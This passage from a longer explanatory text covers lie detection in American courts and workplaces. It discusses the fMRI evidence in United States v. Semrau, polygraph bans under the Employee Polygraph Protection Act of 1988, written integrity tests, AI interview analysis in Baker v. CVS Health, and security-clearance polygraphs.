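When Harrington sought a new trial, the judge was willing to consider his brain-fingerprinting (P300) evidence but found that it would probably not have changed the verdict, and refused the request. In *Harrington v. State* (2003), the Iowa Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had withheld police reports about another suspect. The main witness against him had also withdrawn his testimony. The court said it did not need the brain test to decide the appeal and did not consider it further. Harrington went free, but the decision is not a precedent for admitting brain fingerprinting.

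## United States v. Semrau and brain scans in court

The Iowa judges who freed Terry Harrington did not have to evaluate his brain test, but judges in Tennessee had to evaluate the fMRI scans that Lorne Semrau, a psychologist charged with defrauding public health insurers, offered as evidence of his honesty. In 2012, the federal appeals court hearing his case treated the admissibility of such scans at a criminal trial as a new question in every American jurisdiction.

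### Intent and the billing codes

Semrau owned two companies that sent psychiatrists to nursing homes in Tennessee and Mississippi. The psychiatrists circled a code on a log sheet for each visit, and the companies billed Medicare and Medicaid, which insure mainly older and poorer Americans. Judge Jane Stranch (2012) described how the billing changed in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*. On 1 July 2003, Medicare cut its payment in Mississippi for code 90862, medication management, from $37 to $23. Twenty days later, one of the companies began billing Mississippi visits under code 99312, which paid $45 and typically covered 25 minutes of a doctor's time. Roy Barnes, one of the psychiatrists, usually spent six to eight minutes with a patient. He kept circling 90862 and didn't know what code 99312 was.

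In August Semrau told his staff to bill every service coded 90862 under code 99312 instead. The staff stopped four days after he received a grand jury subpoena in December 2004. Prosecutors charged him with 60 counts of healthcare fraud and 12 of money laundering, and alleged $3 million in fraudulent bills. Some charges concerned the AIMS test, a check for involuntary movements. Prosecutors said he had billed it separately although he knew it was part of the monthly medication visit.

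To convict Semrau of fraud, prosecutors had to prove that he meant to defraud the insurers. Semrau said that the billing codes were confusing and that an insurer's helpline staff had approved his choices. The insurer couldn't find its call records, which wouldn't have shown what anyone said anyway. Much therefore depended on whether the jury believed him, and in late 2009 his lawyer, J. Houston Gordon, contacted Cephos.

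### Three scans

Steven Laken, the chief executive of Cephos, agreed to test Semrau and testify for free. He later acknowledged that the company could profit if courts began to admit its scans. Nobody told the prosecutors about the test, so they couldn't suggest questions or watch.

Laken and Gordon wrote the questions about the charges together. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010) lists 14 of them for the first scan. Only three asked directly whether Semrau had meant to cheat or defraud anyone, and most of the others concerned what the insurer's staff had told him. Laken also included neutral questions, such as "Do you like to swim?", as a baseline.

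For each question about the charges, the screen told Semrau either to lie or to tell the truth. For example, if asked "Did you bill CPT Code 99312 to cheat or defraud Medicare?", he would answer no when told to tell the truth and yes when told to lie. The yes was the lie if he was innocent, and the no was the lie if he was guilty. According to Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability*, Cephos expected more activity in three brain regions when he was actually lying.

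Both sets of answers concerned the charges, so this comparison avoids a weakness of the first playing-card experiment, in which only the lies concerned a card that mattered. But a guilty man who has denied fraud for years may find the denial easy and may have to work harder to say yes when instructed, which would make him look honest. Laken conceded that nobody had studied the effect of a "long-term lie".

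Laken ran two scans on the morning of 30 December 2009, starting at about six o'clock, and a third two weeks later:

| Scan | Subject | Laken's finding | The jury's later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Billing under code 99312 | Not deceptive | Guilty on three counts, not guilty on the rest |
| Second | AIMS tests | Deceptive | Not guilty |
| Third | AIMS tests, with shorter questions | Not deceptive | Not guilty |

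Semrau had complained after the second scan that he was very tired and had trouble reading the long questions, so Laken repeated it at seven in the evening and considered the new result more valid. But Semrau had also mentioned fatigue after the first scan, and Laken admitted under cross-examination that this could make its favourable result inaccurate too.

The jury convicted Semrau only on charges related to the scan he had passed, and acquitted him of all charges related to the scan he had failed. The verdict doesn't prove that the scans were wrong, since an acquittal means only that jurors had a reasonable doubt.

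### What Laken could tell a jury

In May 2010 Magistrate Judge Tu Pham held a two-day hearing on whether the jury should hear from Laken. Laken said his studies had found accuracy rates of 86 to 97 per cent. Under cross-examination he conceded that accuracy had fallen to 71 per cent in a 2009 experiment in which volunteers committed a mock act of sabotage. Semrau, at 63, was older than Laken's volunteers, who were aged 18 to 50. Nobody had tested the method on people accused of real crimes.

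The prosecutor, Stuart Canale, then asked whether Semrau had told the truth on the first question about the charges. Laken said he didn't know, and agreed that he couldn't vouch for any other individual answer. He could say only that Semrau had been truthful overall, and he accepted that Semrau might have lied on some of the most important questions. He couldn't say how many lies a person could tell and still pass.

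Laken described a couple who had come to him for a test. The man failed, and when the woman confronted him, he admitted lying on one of 20 questions. A pass would be reassuring if a single lie always showed up in the overall result, but Laken didn't claim this, and he acknowledged that the man might have told other lies.

Even a correct result would not have established what Semrau was thinking at the time of the events. Laken agreed that a scan shows only whether people believe what they are saying in the scanner, and Semrau's scans took place six to eight years after the alleged conduct. A man who knew in 2003 that he was overcharging might have persuaded himself by 2009 that the helpline had approved it.

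### The misread 6 per cent

Laken discounted the second scan in his report, writing that a positive result in a person claiming to tell the truth "is accurate only 6% of the time", a figure he took from research on false positives. He testified that fMRI lie detection had "a huge false positive problem". Truthful people appeared deceptive 60 to 70 per cent of the time, he said, and only 6 per cent of them had passed in one 2009 study.

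That last figure is the test's specificity, the share of truthful people it clears. Laken treated it as the chance that someone who fails is lying. This is the confusion behind the prosecutor's fallacy, although here it helped the defendant.

If 100 liars and 100 truthful people take the test and it catches every liar, its specificity of 6 per cent means that 94 of the truthful people also fail. Of the 194 people who fail, 100, or about 52 per cent, are lying. If nine in ten of the people tested were liars, about 91 per cent of those who failed would be lying. In both cases a failed scan barely changes the probability that a person is lying, because almost everybody fails.

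For Laken's claim to be right with equal numbers of liars and truthful people, the test would have to flag 94 truthful people for every six liars. Reversing the results of such a test would make it a good lie detector. Peter Imrey, a statistician who testified for the prosecution, called the claim "mathematically, statistically and scientifically incorrect". The second scan was therefore very weak evidence that Semrau had lied, as Laken argued, but it wasn't evidence that he had told the truth.

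Laken's claim about the third scan has a similar problem. He wrote that such a finding is "100% accurate in determining truthfulness from a truthful person", but its value as evidence depends on how often liars pass. If truthful people pass only 6 per cent of the time, a pass is good evidence of honesty only if liars pass much more rarely. If 6 per cent of liars also passed, a pass would not be evidence of honesty. The studies were too small to rule this out, since a test that caught all 30 liars in a study could still miss nearly one in ten liars in general.

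The 6 per cent figure also fits poorly with Semrau's other two results. A truthful person with a 6 per cent chance of passing each scan would pass at least two out of three about 1 per cent of the time.

The larger problem is that an examiner who accepts this reasoning can never conclude that a client is lying, because he treats every failed scan as a probable false alarm that justifies another and stops testing after a pass. A guilty client could keep trying until he passed, as Judge Goodwin had warned about secret polygraph tests. Laken testified that nobody would have released the results if they had been unfavourable. Pham wondered whether a fourth scan would have shown deception again.

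### Two grounds for exclusion

Pham accepted that Laken was qualified and that two of the *Daubert* factors favoured Semrau, because researchers could test the method and had published peer-reviewed studies of it. The other factors counted against Semrau because nobody knew the error rate outside the laboratory, the field had no agreed standards for real examinations, and none of the studies Laken cited had rescanned people who failed.

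Scientists also did not generally accept the method for real cases. Three researchers, two of them scientific advisers to Cephos, had supplied written statements supporting Semrau. But in 2008 the same three had written that fMRI was "currently not ready to be used in real-world lie detection". Pham gave their statements little weight, partly because the prosecutors couldn't question the researchers.

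Pham recommended excluding Laken's testimony, and the trial judge adopted his report in full. After a 12-day trial, the jury convicted Semrau on three counts of healthcare fraud, all involving Barnes's patients. The judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to repay $245,435.

In September 2012 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan, unanimously upheld the conviction. Stranch's opinion gave two grounds for excluding the brain scan evidence, either of which would have been enough. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to be reliable, but Cephos had not tested its method on real lies with serious consequences, and its tests of Semrau differed from those in its studies. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence that is more likely to mislead or prejudice a jury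 than to help it. Semrau had risked nothing by taking a secret test, he wanted to use the result to bolster his own credibility, and Laken couldn't connect it to any particular statement.

Semrau relied on a 1993 decision in which the same court had admitted DNA evidence when it was new, remarking that every useful development "must have its first day in court". Stranch replied by citing Justice Thomas's distinction in *Scheffer* between DNA experts and lie-detection experts. She added that a finding of general truthfulness didn't help jurors who had to judge dozens of separate bills. Such a finding was consistent with their verdict that he was guilty of only a small part of the alleged fraud.

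She also doubted that anyone could test the method on real lies. Only Semrau knew whether he had meant to cheat, so nobody else could check whether his scans were right. This problem is serious for crimes of intent but less so for others. Researchers could scan suspects in cases where a recording or DNA later settles what happened, although such cases may be unusual in other ways. Pham had written that better laboratory work might one day be enough for a court to admit the method, even without a known real-world error rate.

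Stranch also left open the possibility that a trial judge might eventually find some advancing technology valuable enough to admit, and called the prospect of such evidence "undoubtedly intriguing and, perhaps, a little scary". Some of the Rule 403 objections would be easy to meet, since prosecutors could help write the questions and a better scanner might be able to judge single answers. But the worry that the test could take over the jury's role would grow as the test improved.

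### A co-worker in Brooklyn and a soldier in Maryland

On the second day of Pham's hearing, Robert Miller, a state judge in Brooklyn, published his reasons for rejecting another Cephos scan in *Wilson v Corestaff Servs. L.P.* (2010). Cynette Wilson was suing a temporary employment agency for retaliation. According to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer Loses Bid to Use MRI as Lie Detector*, the parties disputed whether a supervisor had said that the agency shouldn't place her in jobs because she had once complained of sexual harassment. The supervisor denied it, but a co-worker supported Wilson's account, and her lawyer wanted a scan to show that the co-worker was telling the truth.

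Miller refused without holding a hearing on the science. He reasoned that credibility was for the jury to decide and that the method failed New York's *Frye* test of general acceptance. The parties settled, so no higher court reviewed his decision.

In Maryland, Judge Eric Johnson heard three days of testimony in *State v. Smith* before reaching the same result. Gary Smith and Michael McQueen had served together as Army Rangers and shared an apartment, where McQueen died of a gunshot wound in September 2006. Smith first told detectives that he had come home to find McQueen dead and no gun in the apartment. He then said he had found a gun in McQueen's hand, and finally that he had been there when McQueen shot himself. He admitted throwing the gun, which was his own, into a lake. A jury convicted him of murder in 2008, but an appeal court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had excluded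 evidence about McQueen's state of mind.

Laris (2012), in *Debate on brain scans as lie detectors highlighted in Maryland murder trial*, described the scans of Smith's brain that No Lie MRI arranged. Technicians told Smith to lie about his military service, for example by denying that he had been deployed to Iraq. They then asked whether he had shot McQueen. Frank Haist, a psychiatry professor who analysed the scans for the company, said that Smith's brain activity when he denied shooting McQueen didn't look the way it did when he lied as instructed.

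This comparison was weaker than the one in Semrau's case. Smith told the known lies on instruction, about a harmless fact, while the other answers concerned his friend's death. Even if he was guilty, his brain might have responded differently to the two kinds of lie. Elizabeth Phelps, a New York University neuroscientist, told the court there was no evidence that the scans could reveal "a real-world, self-serving lie". Haist himself said that the MRI "is not a truth machine".

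Johnson found the subject "absolutely fascinating" but excluded the scans under the *Frye* test because the experts disagreed. A second jury convicted Smith in 2012, and an appeal court overturned that verdict too. Before the third trial, according to VICE's *Lie Detector Brain Scans Could Be the Future of Murder Trials*, a judge refused a new hearing on the scans. Smith then entered an Alford plea, in which a defendant maintains his innocence but accepts that prosecutors have enough evidence to convict him.

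### Scholars on the rulings

Stanford law professor Hank Greely wrote in *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* that the appeal ruling was right, given what was known at the time. He and his colleagues had given the prosecutor information before the hearing, so he was not a neutral observer.

*More on Semrau* (2012), a post on a blog about forensic science and law, accepted the outcome but criticized the reasoning. It argued that testability alone is little evidence that a method works, since even the theory that the moon will turn into green cheese in 2075 is testable. It also objected that the court had confused whether laboratory studies were realistic with whether examiners had a clear protocol. To explain why a lie with grave consequences might be harder to detect than a trivial one, the post said that, unlike a fingerprint, which is the same whether or not someone leaves it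 during a crime, brain activity may change with the stakes.

Daniel Langleben, who had led the playing-card experiments, and the law professor Jane Moriarty agreed in *Using Brain Imaging for Lie Detection* (2012) that the real-world error rate was unknown. They proposed publicly funded clinical trials at several research centres.

They also set out the case for admission. Jurors judge credibility badly, and courts routinely accept handwriting and tool-mark comparisons with less experimental support. An expert could give jurors the known error rates instead of telling them that a witness was truthful. Haist made a similar complaint about Smith's trials, where experts for each side drew opposite conclusions from the same blood spatter. These comparisons are fair, but they support excluding weak forensic evidence at least as much as admitting more of it.

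Jed Rakoff, a federal judge, was sceptical for a different reason. In a publication of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he argued that cross-examination was the better way to find the truth, and asked whether a scan could distinguish among lies of omission, white lies and half-truths. Semrau's defence could have been a half-truth if he had received some advice from the helpline but exaggerated how far it justified his bills.

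### Attempts at admission since

By February 2016 scientific opinion had not changed, according to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience. After Smith's plea, PBS's *Could brain scans determine guilt or innocence in court* reported that fMRI lie detection had still not been used as evidence in court. Joel Huizenga, whose company Truthful Brain was involved in Smith's scans, hoped to change that with another case. The closest thing to an exception is an earlier challenge to a conviction in South Carolina, in which Laken said he had testified about a scan. It is unclear how the court used his testimony, and apparently nobody contested its admissibility.

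Langleben and Moriarty thought brain scans might be admitted as evidence through such challenges or in death-penalty sentencing, where judges often let defendants present evidence that would fail the usual tests. In a 2009 Illinois case, an expert discussed fMRI scans at sentencing to support a diagnosis of psychopathy, not to show whether the defendant was lying. A 2011 French law allowed brain imaging in expert evidence for the courts, although none of the neuroscientists consulted had encouraged it. France excluded functional imaging from such evidence in 2021.

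Gary Gibson, a California law professor, told VICE that a single willing judge could start the process, probably in a civil case, where only money is at stake. Wilson's case was civil, but the judge refused to hold a hearing.

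## Lie detectors at work and the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988

Until the end of 1988, employers in most American states could reject applicants because of polygraph results that few judges would have let a jury hear. Leonarde Keeler had sold polygraph tests to businesses early in the instrument's history, and by the 1980s private companies were by far its biggest users. At the first of two hearings in the House Committee on Education and Labor's *Polygraph Testing in the Private Work Force* (1987), Pat Williams, the Montana congressman who led the campaign for a ban, said that examiners had given about two million tests in the previous year. He said this was three times as many as a decade earlier, and that 98 per cent were for private businesses.

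### Testing applicants and staff

The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), a report on the Senate's version of the ban, estimated that 70 per cent of employers' polygraph tests were of job applicants, 15 per cent were random checks on staff, and 15 per cent concerned a particular incident, such as a theft.

A polygraph test cost $50 to $60 on average, which made it a cheap way to vet people. It was also quick. Guard companies in New York had to wait more than four months for the state to check a new guard's criminal record, while many workplace polygraph tests lasted no more than 15 minutes, far less than a police examination. F. Lee Bailey, a well-known lawyer and polygraph advocate, told senators that such short sessions were not polygraph tests. William Scheve, the president of the American Polygraph Association, had no confidence in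 them either, but he thought that careful examiners screened applicants with 85 to 95 per cent accuracy. Edward Katkin, testifying for the American Psychological Association, said that no studies had measured the accuracy of employment screening. Accuracy is hard to measure because a company that turns down everyone who fails never learns which of them would have stolen.

Examiners usually asked applicants about past thefts and drug use, mixed with neutral questions. Some also asked about marital status, illnesses, sexual habits and arrests that had not led to a conviction, according to complaints received by the Legal Action Center, a New York law firm that represented rejected workers.

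One of its clients, whom it called Mr R, was a 26-year-old junior manager at a New York bank. When a customer reported money missing, the bank tested the employees at his branch, and the examiner decided that he was lying. The bank had no other evidence against him. Mr R asked the bank to press criminal charges so that he could clear his name in court, but it fired him instead. For two years he had to tell interviewers why he had left, and nobody hired him. He went on public assistance and eventually found low-paid work in a warehouse.

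A second client, Mr C, had managed a department store's toy department for 13 years. He had a stutter and high blood pressure. His first examiner saw a problem with his answer about marking down merchandise. A second examiner saw no problem there but decided he had lied about stealing. The store fired him even though the two results conflicted.

People who passed could suffer too. Michael Darby managed a jewellery store in Georgia that had never had a theft. After thefts at another branch, the chain tested staff across the area, and his examination lasted two and a half hours. A colleague of the examiner then told him to confess or lose his job, and said he could clear his conscience by writing down everything he knew about his co-workers, including gossip. Darby wrote about their drug use outside work, took another test and passed. The company then fired two of his staff.

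### What employers wanted from the test

Employers had a real problem with theft. George Darden, a Georgia congressman who wanted to regulate polygraph testing rather than ban it, said crimes against business cost at least $40 billion a year and perhaps $200 billion. Such a wide range suggests nobody had measured the losses well. He also said banks lost 17 times as much money to crimes by insiders as to robberies.

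Orkin, a pest-control company, argued that customers relied on it to check the technicians it sent into more than 1.5 million homes. In February 1987 it processed 951 applicants and rejected 154 of them for admitting to things such as habitual drug use or crimes before the polygraph test. It let 38 per cent continue in the hiring process although the examiner had judged them deceptive or borderline. Much of the benefit Orkin got from polygraph testing therefore came from admissions, and it often disregarded the charts.

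John Beary, a doctor who testified for the American Medical Association, called the polygraph an "electronic scarecrow" and said it would work as well unplugged. He added that many applicants admit to stealing from past employers when asked on a written form. If so, Orkin might have obtained some of its 154 admissions without a polygraph.

Wells Fargo's guard business made a stronger argument for screening job applicants. Connecticut banned such tests, and in 1983 a man who had joined the company's armoured-car service there stole $7 million and fled the country. If a company may test staff only after a theft, it can't test a thief who has already fled. The argument assumes that a polygraph would have caught him when he applied, but nobody knew whether it would have.

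The most useful evidence would have been a comparison of theft losses in states that banned polygraph testing and states that allowed it. Paul Henry, a Michigan congressman, had spent years asking the industry for this comparison and received nothing. The head of the Zale jewellery chain said the company's losses were four times higher where it couldn't test, but he never supplied the figures. The Senate committee found no evidence that businesses lost more to employee theft in states with a ban.

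### The case against

Katkin objected that when few workers are dishonest, even a fairly accurate test can flag mostly honest people. If one worker in ten is dishonest and the test is right 85 per cent of the time, 61 per cent of the people it flags are honest. Applying these rates to two million tests, he estimated that about 268,000 innocent people had failed in one year. The Senate committee thought that a ban would spare 100,000 to 300,000 people from wrongly losing job opportunities. Both estimates depend on accuracy figures that nobody had established for this kind of testing, but the number of innocent people affected would be large under any plausible assumption.

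Beary described a 1986 experiment by the television programme *60 Minutes*, which hired three polygraph companies to find out which employee had taken a missing camera. The programme told each company that a different person was under suspicion. All the employees were telling the truth. Each examiner named the suspect he had heard about as the thief. Three examiners are too few to estimate an error rate, but the experiment shows how a test result can repeat an employer's suspicion.

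The Legal Action Center also had evidence that results differed by race. At one department store, where examiners tested more than 1,000 applicants over 15 months, 73.4 per cent of white applicants passed, compared with 63.6 per cent of black applicants. A statistician calculated that chance alone would produce such a gap about once in 1,000 times. It isn't clear from these figures whether the instrument, the examiners or something else about the applicants caused the gap, but the store was using a test that nobody had shown to work, and it was rejecting black applicants more often.

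The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposed testing even if it became accurate, because it considered the test an invasion of privacy and an affront to dignity. It also rejected the argument that employees had consented. Companies usually asked people to sign a form saying the test was voluntary, but many signed because they would otherwise lose the job. Scheve replied that a good examiner never tests anyone against their will and that a person can always walk out. Darby had signed such a form and stayed because he expected to lose his job if he left.

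### Fifty states, four kinds of law

An ACLU survey in the hearing record found that 12 states and the District of Columbia barred most private employers from requiring or requesting a test. Another ten barred them from requiring one but let them request one. Nineteen states only licensed examiners or regulated how they worked, and nine had no law on the subject.

Employers could avoid a ban on requiring polygraph tests by testing people in another state. Maryland had such a ban, so a New York firm told one man he would get a job at a bank in Baltimore if he passed a test in New York. A company could also hire someone in Virginia, test them there and transfer them to the District of Columbia.

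Licensing did little for workers either. ACLU offices in the 19 licensing states received about 1,500 calls a year about polygraph tests, while the state boards had recorded fewer than 100 complaints, some of them over several years. Georgia had such a board, but Darby had never heard of it before his test, and he was afraid to complain while he still worked for the company.

### How the bill passed

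Members of Congress introduced almost 50 bills to ban or limit workplace testing between 1973 and 1988. The House passed one in 1986 by 236 votes to 173, after adding exemptions for several industries, but the Senate did not vote on its own version before the session ended. On 4 November 1987 the House passed a new bill by 254 to 158, with exemptions for two industries.

Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Orrin Hatch, a Republican, thought that exempting favoured industries made little sense, since a test that fails in a restaurant will also fail in a warehouse. Their bill instead banned screening, for which the committee had found no credible evidence of accuracy, and allowed polygraph tests about a specific loss, for which it had found some. Associations of bankers, grocers, restaurants and retailers that had opposed the House bill supported this one.

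The Justice Department objected that the states should decide the issue. Its witness took no position on whether the polygraph worked, and said the department would recommend a veto. Darden complained of a double standard, because the government would keep using a test that it denied to everyone else. The Senate committee answered that the Constitution already protects public employees, but not private ones, from their employers.

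The Senate passed the bill on 3 March 1988, and both chambers approved a compromise in June. President Reagan signed it on 27 June, and it took effect six months later. The final text combined the two approaches by allowing tests about a specific loss and exempting two industries.

### What the Act prohibits

The U.S. *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* counts a polygraph, a voice stress analyser or any similar mechanical or electrical device as a lie detector if someone uses it or its results to give a "diagnostic opinion" about a person's honesty. The Senate committee wanted the definition to cover devices not yet invented. It explained that drug tests and telephones are not lie detectors, even though an employer can use a telephone to check an applicant's story.

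Private employers may not require, request or even suggest a lie-detector test. They may not use the results of a test or ask about them, so a shop can't ask an applicant how she did on a polygraph for an earlier job. They may not fire, discipline or turn down anyone for refusing or failing a test, or punish anyone for complaining or testifying about a violation. Employees and applicants can't sign away these rights in advance, which ended waivers like Darby's.

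The exemptions differ in who may be tested and with what:

| Who may test | Whom they may test | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, state and local governments | Their own staff and applicants, whom the Act leaves out | Any |
| The federal government, for intelligence or counterintelligence | Staff of certain defence, nuclear, intelligence and FBI contractors, and some consultants with access to top-secret information | Any |
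| Guard, armoured-car and alarm companies | Applicants who would protect sites such as power plants and water supplies, or cash and other valuables | Polygraph only |
| Companies authorised to make, distribute or dispense controlled drugs | Applicants who would have direct access to the drugs, and current staff during an investigation | Polygraph only |
| Any other private employer | Current staff, during an investigation of a specific loss | Polygraph only |

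A private company breaks the law if it uses a voice analyser on a suspected thief, however good its reasons for suspecting him. Drug companies have more freedom than other employers to use polygraphs. When investigating missing drugs, they may ask a current employee to take a polygraph test if the person merely had access to the drugs or to the people involved. A grocer investigating missing cash also needs a reason to suspect that particular employee.

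### A theft from a warehouse

Suppose 40 laptops disappear from a locked warehouse cage over a weekend. Twelve employees know the code, and the manager wants to give all of them a polygraph test.

The employer can begin only because there is a specific loss. If an annual stock count had come up 2 per cent short, he would have no incident to investigate. The loss doesn't have to be a theft of goods. According to the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources, money laundering by an employee would also count as a loss, even if the company made a short-term profit from it.

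All 12 had access, but the manager also needs a reasonable suspicion that the person he tests was involved. The committee described reasonable suspicion as an "observable articulable basis in fact", such as a discrepancy in someone's account. One employee, Dana, says she was out of town all weekend, but the door log records her badge being used to enter the building on Sunday night. The manager may ask only Dana to take a test.

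This condition also makes a failed test more informative, because Dana is already a likely suspect and the other 11 are not. At the error rates used earlier, testing all 12 would flag nearly two innocent people on average.

Before the test, the manager must give Dana a written statement that identifies the missing laptops, states that she had access to them and explains why he suspects her. Someone with authority to bind the company must sign it, and the company must keep it for three years. The manager must also tell her in writing when and where the test will take place, what the instruments do, and whether the room has a camera or a two-way mirror. She may consult a lawyer or an employee representative before each phase of the test. Someone must read her a notice, which she signs, explaining that the company can't make the test a condition of her job and may use what she says as evidence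 against her.

Dana sees every question beforehand and can stop at any time. The examiner may not ask about her religion, politics, sexual behaviour, union activities or opinions on race. If a doctor has provided sufficient written evidence that her health could distort the recordings, she cannot be tested. That rule might have protected Mr C, who had a stutter and high blood pressure. The test must last at least 90 minutes, which rules out the 15-minute sessions that Bailey objected to, and an examiner may conduct no more than five tests a day. The examiner must have a licence if the state requires one, and may not recommend whether the company should keep her.

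If an employee fails a polygraph test, the employer must interview her again before acting on the result and give her the examiner's written conclusion, the questions and her charts. The employer can't fire her because of the charts or because she refused the test without additional supporting evidence.

This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because the evidence that justified requesting the test can also serve as the additional evidence. In Dana's case, the badge record and her false story would be enough. An employer with enough evidence to request a test has therefore already met much of the requirement for firing someone who fails or refuses it. Anything Dana admits during the test can count too, and the company may report an admission of a crime to the police. It may not tell her next employer that she failed unless she gives written permission naming that employer.

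### Penalties and enforcement

The Labor Department can fine an employer who breaks any of these rules and ask a federal court to stop the violations. Congress set the maximum fine at $10,000, which inflation adjustments had raised to $26,262 by 2025. Employees and applicants can also sue in federal or state court within three years. A judge can order the employer to hire or reinstate them and pay lost wages, and may also award them legal costs. Stricter state laws and union agreements remain in force, except where the federal government is conducting a security test or a government is the employer.

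The condition about suspicion is easy to break. In *Polkey v. Transtecs Corp.* (2005), a contractor that ran the mailroom at a naval air station in Florida asked its mailroom staff to take polygraph tests after someone opened mail there, and fired a supervisor who refused. A federal appeals court ruled against the company because working in the mailroom was not enough to make her a suspect. The company also couldn't rely on the national defence exemption, which covers tests by the federal government but not by its contractors.

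Some accounts credit the Act with eliminating about 85 per cent of private polygraph tests. This equals the sum of the Senate committee's figures for tests of applicants (70 per cent) and random checks (15 per cent), so it may be an estimate made before the ban rather than a later count. The actual reduction could be smaller, because guard and drug companies may still screen applicants, or larger, because many employers who could test after a theft may find the procedure too much trouble.

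### The turn to written tests

Robert Fitzpatrick, an employment lawyer, told the House Committee on Education and Labor that if Congress banned the polygraph, written honesty tests would become "the rage of the future". He wanted the ban to include them. The Senate committee left the written tests out because it had heard few complaints and little evidence of abuse.

Some written integrity tests have questions about past dishonesty or attitudes to theft, and others use personality questions to infer reliability. About a dozen were on the market by 1987. Scheve said that publishers usually checked their tests against the polygraph, which he considered more accurate than the tests. Agreement with the polygraph is poor evidence that a test predicts theft, because the polygraph had never been validated for screening applicants.

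The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed integrity tests in 1990 and concluded that the research neither clearly supported nor clearly refuted the claim that they predict dishonesty. In 1993 Deniz Ones, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Frank Schmidt pooled studies covering more than 500,000 people and estimated a correlation of 0.41 between test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance. Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues used stricter criteria in 2012 and found a correlation of about 0.15, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the differences in people's performance. Studies by the tests' publishers found higher correlations than those by independent researchers. A large employer might still benefit on average from using the tests, but they are of little use for predicting whether a particular applicant will steal.

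Written tests are less intrusive than a polygraph because no one attaches sensors to the applicant, but they leave the applicant with fewer rights. Dana can see her charts and consult a lawyer, while someone who fails a written test may never learn why the company rejected them, and the Act gives them no right to find out.

### Baker v. CVS Health

Massachusetts defines a lie detector test more broadly than the federal act does. Its definition covers any device, mechanism, instrument or written examination used to help detect deception, verify truthfulness or give an opinion about a person's honesty. Employers must also include a notice in job applications that these tests are banned.

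Brendan Baker sued under this law after applying for a job at CVS Health. CVS had him record a video interview through HireVue, a hiring-software company. According to his complaint, AI software from Affectiva analysed his facial expressions, eye contact and voice, and CVS used the results to judge qualities including his integrity. He argued that this was a lie-detector test and that CVS had not given him the required notice.

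CVS asked the federal court in Boston to dismiss the case, arguing that Baker couldn't sue over a missing notice and had suffered no injury. Judge Patti Saris refused in February 2024. The two sides reportedly settled later that year, so the court never decided whether the software was a lie detector.

The wording of the law favored Baker because coverage depends on what an employer uses a tool for, not on what the tool measures. If a program analyzes a person's face and rates their honesty, the result is hard to distinguish from that of a lie detector. An employer could argue that scoring integrity, a character trait, is different from deciding whether a particular answer is false, and that human interviewers form opinions about honesty all the time. That argument is weaker in Massachusetts than elsewhere because the state's definition of a lie detector includes opinions about a person's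 honesty in general.

It is harder to say whether the federal Act covers interview software, because the Act applies only to devices similar to a polygraph or voice analyser, and Congress deliberately left out written tests. Software that analyses an applicant's voice for stress closely resembles a voice stress analyser. Software that scores only a transcript of the answers is more like a written integrity test, which private employers may use in most states. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces in its new assessments, but it continued to analyse what applicants said.

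## Polygraph screening in government security agencies

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act does not apply to government employers, so the CIA may give applicants a polygraph test even though a department store may not. Anyone who handles classified American information needs a security clearance, an official decision that they can be trusted with it. The largest intelligence agencies also require a polygraph test, and staff usually take another about every five years, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). Some tests cover only spying, sabotage and unauthorised contacts with foreigners. Others also cover crime, drug use and lies on the application form.

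### What a failed test does

The examiner reports that the charts show deception, no deception or nothing conclusive, and a senior examiner usually checks them. A security official called an adjudicator, not the examiner, then decides whether to grant the clearance, weighing the result with the person's debts, foreign relatives, criminal record and other information. Under government-wide guidelines that took effect in 2017, officials may not act against someone solely because of an examiner's reading of the charts.

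This protection has a gap, because examiners ask people to explain their reactions, and the explanations count as information. Brian O'Neill, who spent 27 years at the CIA and oversaw vetting in the intelligence agencies, described this in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, carried by the Hindustan Times. When an examiner mentioned an anomaly, strong applicants sometimes volunteered a minor security lapse, an undeclared relationship or drug use from decades earlier. These admissions would not have disqualified the applicants, but they changed how officials saw them. O'Neill also knew of agencies that halted clearances after strong reactions to questions about drugs or foreign contacts, although nobody documented disqualifying behaviour.

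Employees who lose a security clearance often lose the job that requires it, but a 1995 executive order gives them some rights. The agency must explain its reasons in writing, as far as secrecy allows. The employee can reply, appear in person and appeal to a panel of at least three people, though the head of the agency can withhold these steps on national security grounds. Outside review is limited. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals may not reconsider whether someone deserved a clearance, and courts have generally declined to do so as well.

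Applicants usually have fewer rights than employees. An agency can withdraw a conditional job offer or stop processing the application without formally denying a clearance, which leaves the applicant with no denial to appeal. Applicants whom the FBI and the Secret Service had rejected after polygraph tests sued over the practice in *Croddy v. FBI*, and a federal judge ruled against them in 2006.

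An inconclusive result normally leads to another test. This is fairer than treating it as a failure, but an applicant can lose the job because of the delay. People who are hard to test may never get a clear result. In *Safeguarding National Security Information and Polygraph Examinations of Federal Employees* (Willard, 1983), Richard Willard, a Justice Department official who defended the polygraph to Congress, acknowledged that there are "always a few people who do not test well". He also said that most federal programmes let employees who failed take a second test with a different examiner.

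### From Oak Ridge to NSDD-84

The American government began screening large numbers of workers with polygraphs in 1946, when Leonarde Keeler tested staff at the Oak Ridge nuclear plant in Tennessee. The Atomic Energy Commission ended that programme in 1953, but by then the intelligence agencies had started their own. The CIA began testing in 1948, a year after it was founded. The forerunner of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, followed in 1951, when it had a backlog of recruits waiting for clearances.

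In 1965 a House committee concluded that there was no lie detector, "neither man nor machine". Three years later the Civil Service Commission barred most agencies from using the polygraph to screen applicants for ordinary federal jobs, but made an exception for agencies with highly sensitive intelligence work. For the next fifteen years, routine screening was mostly confined to the CIA and the NSA.

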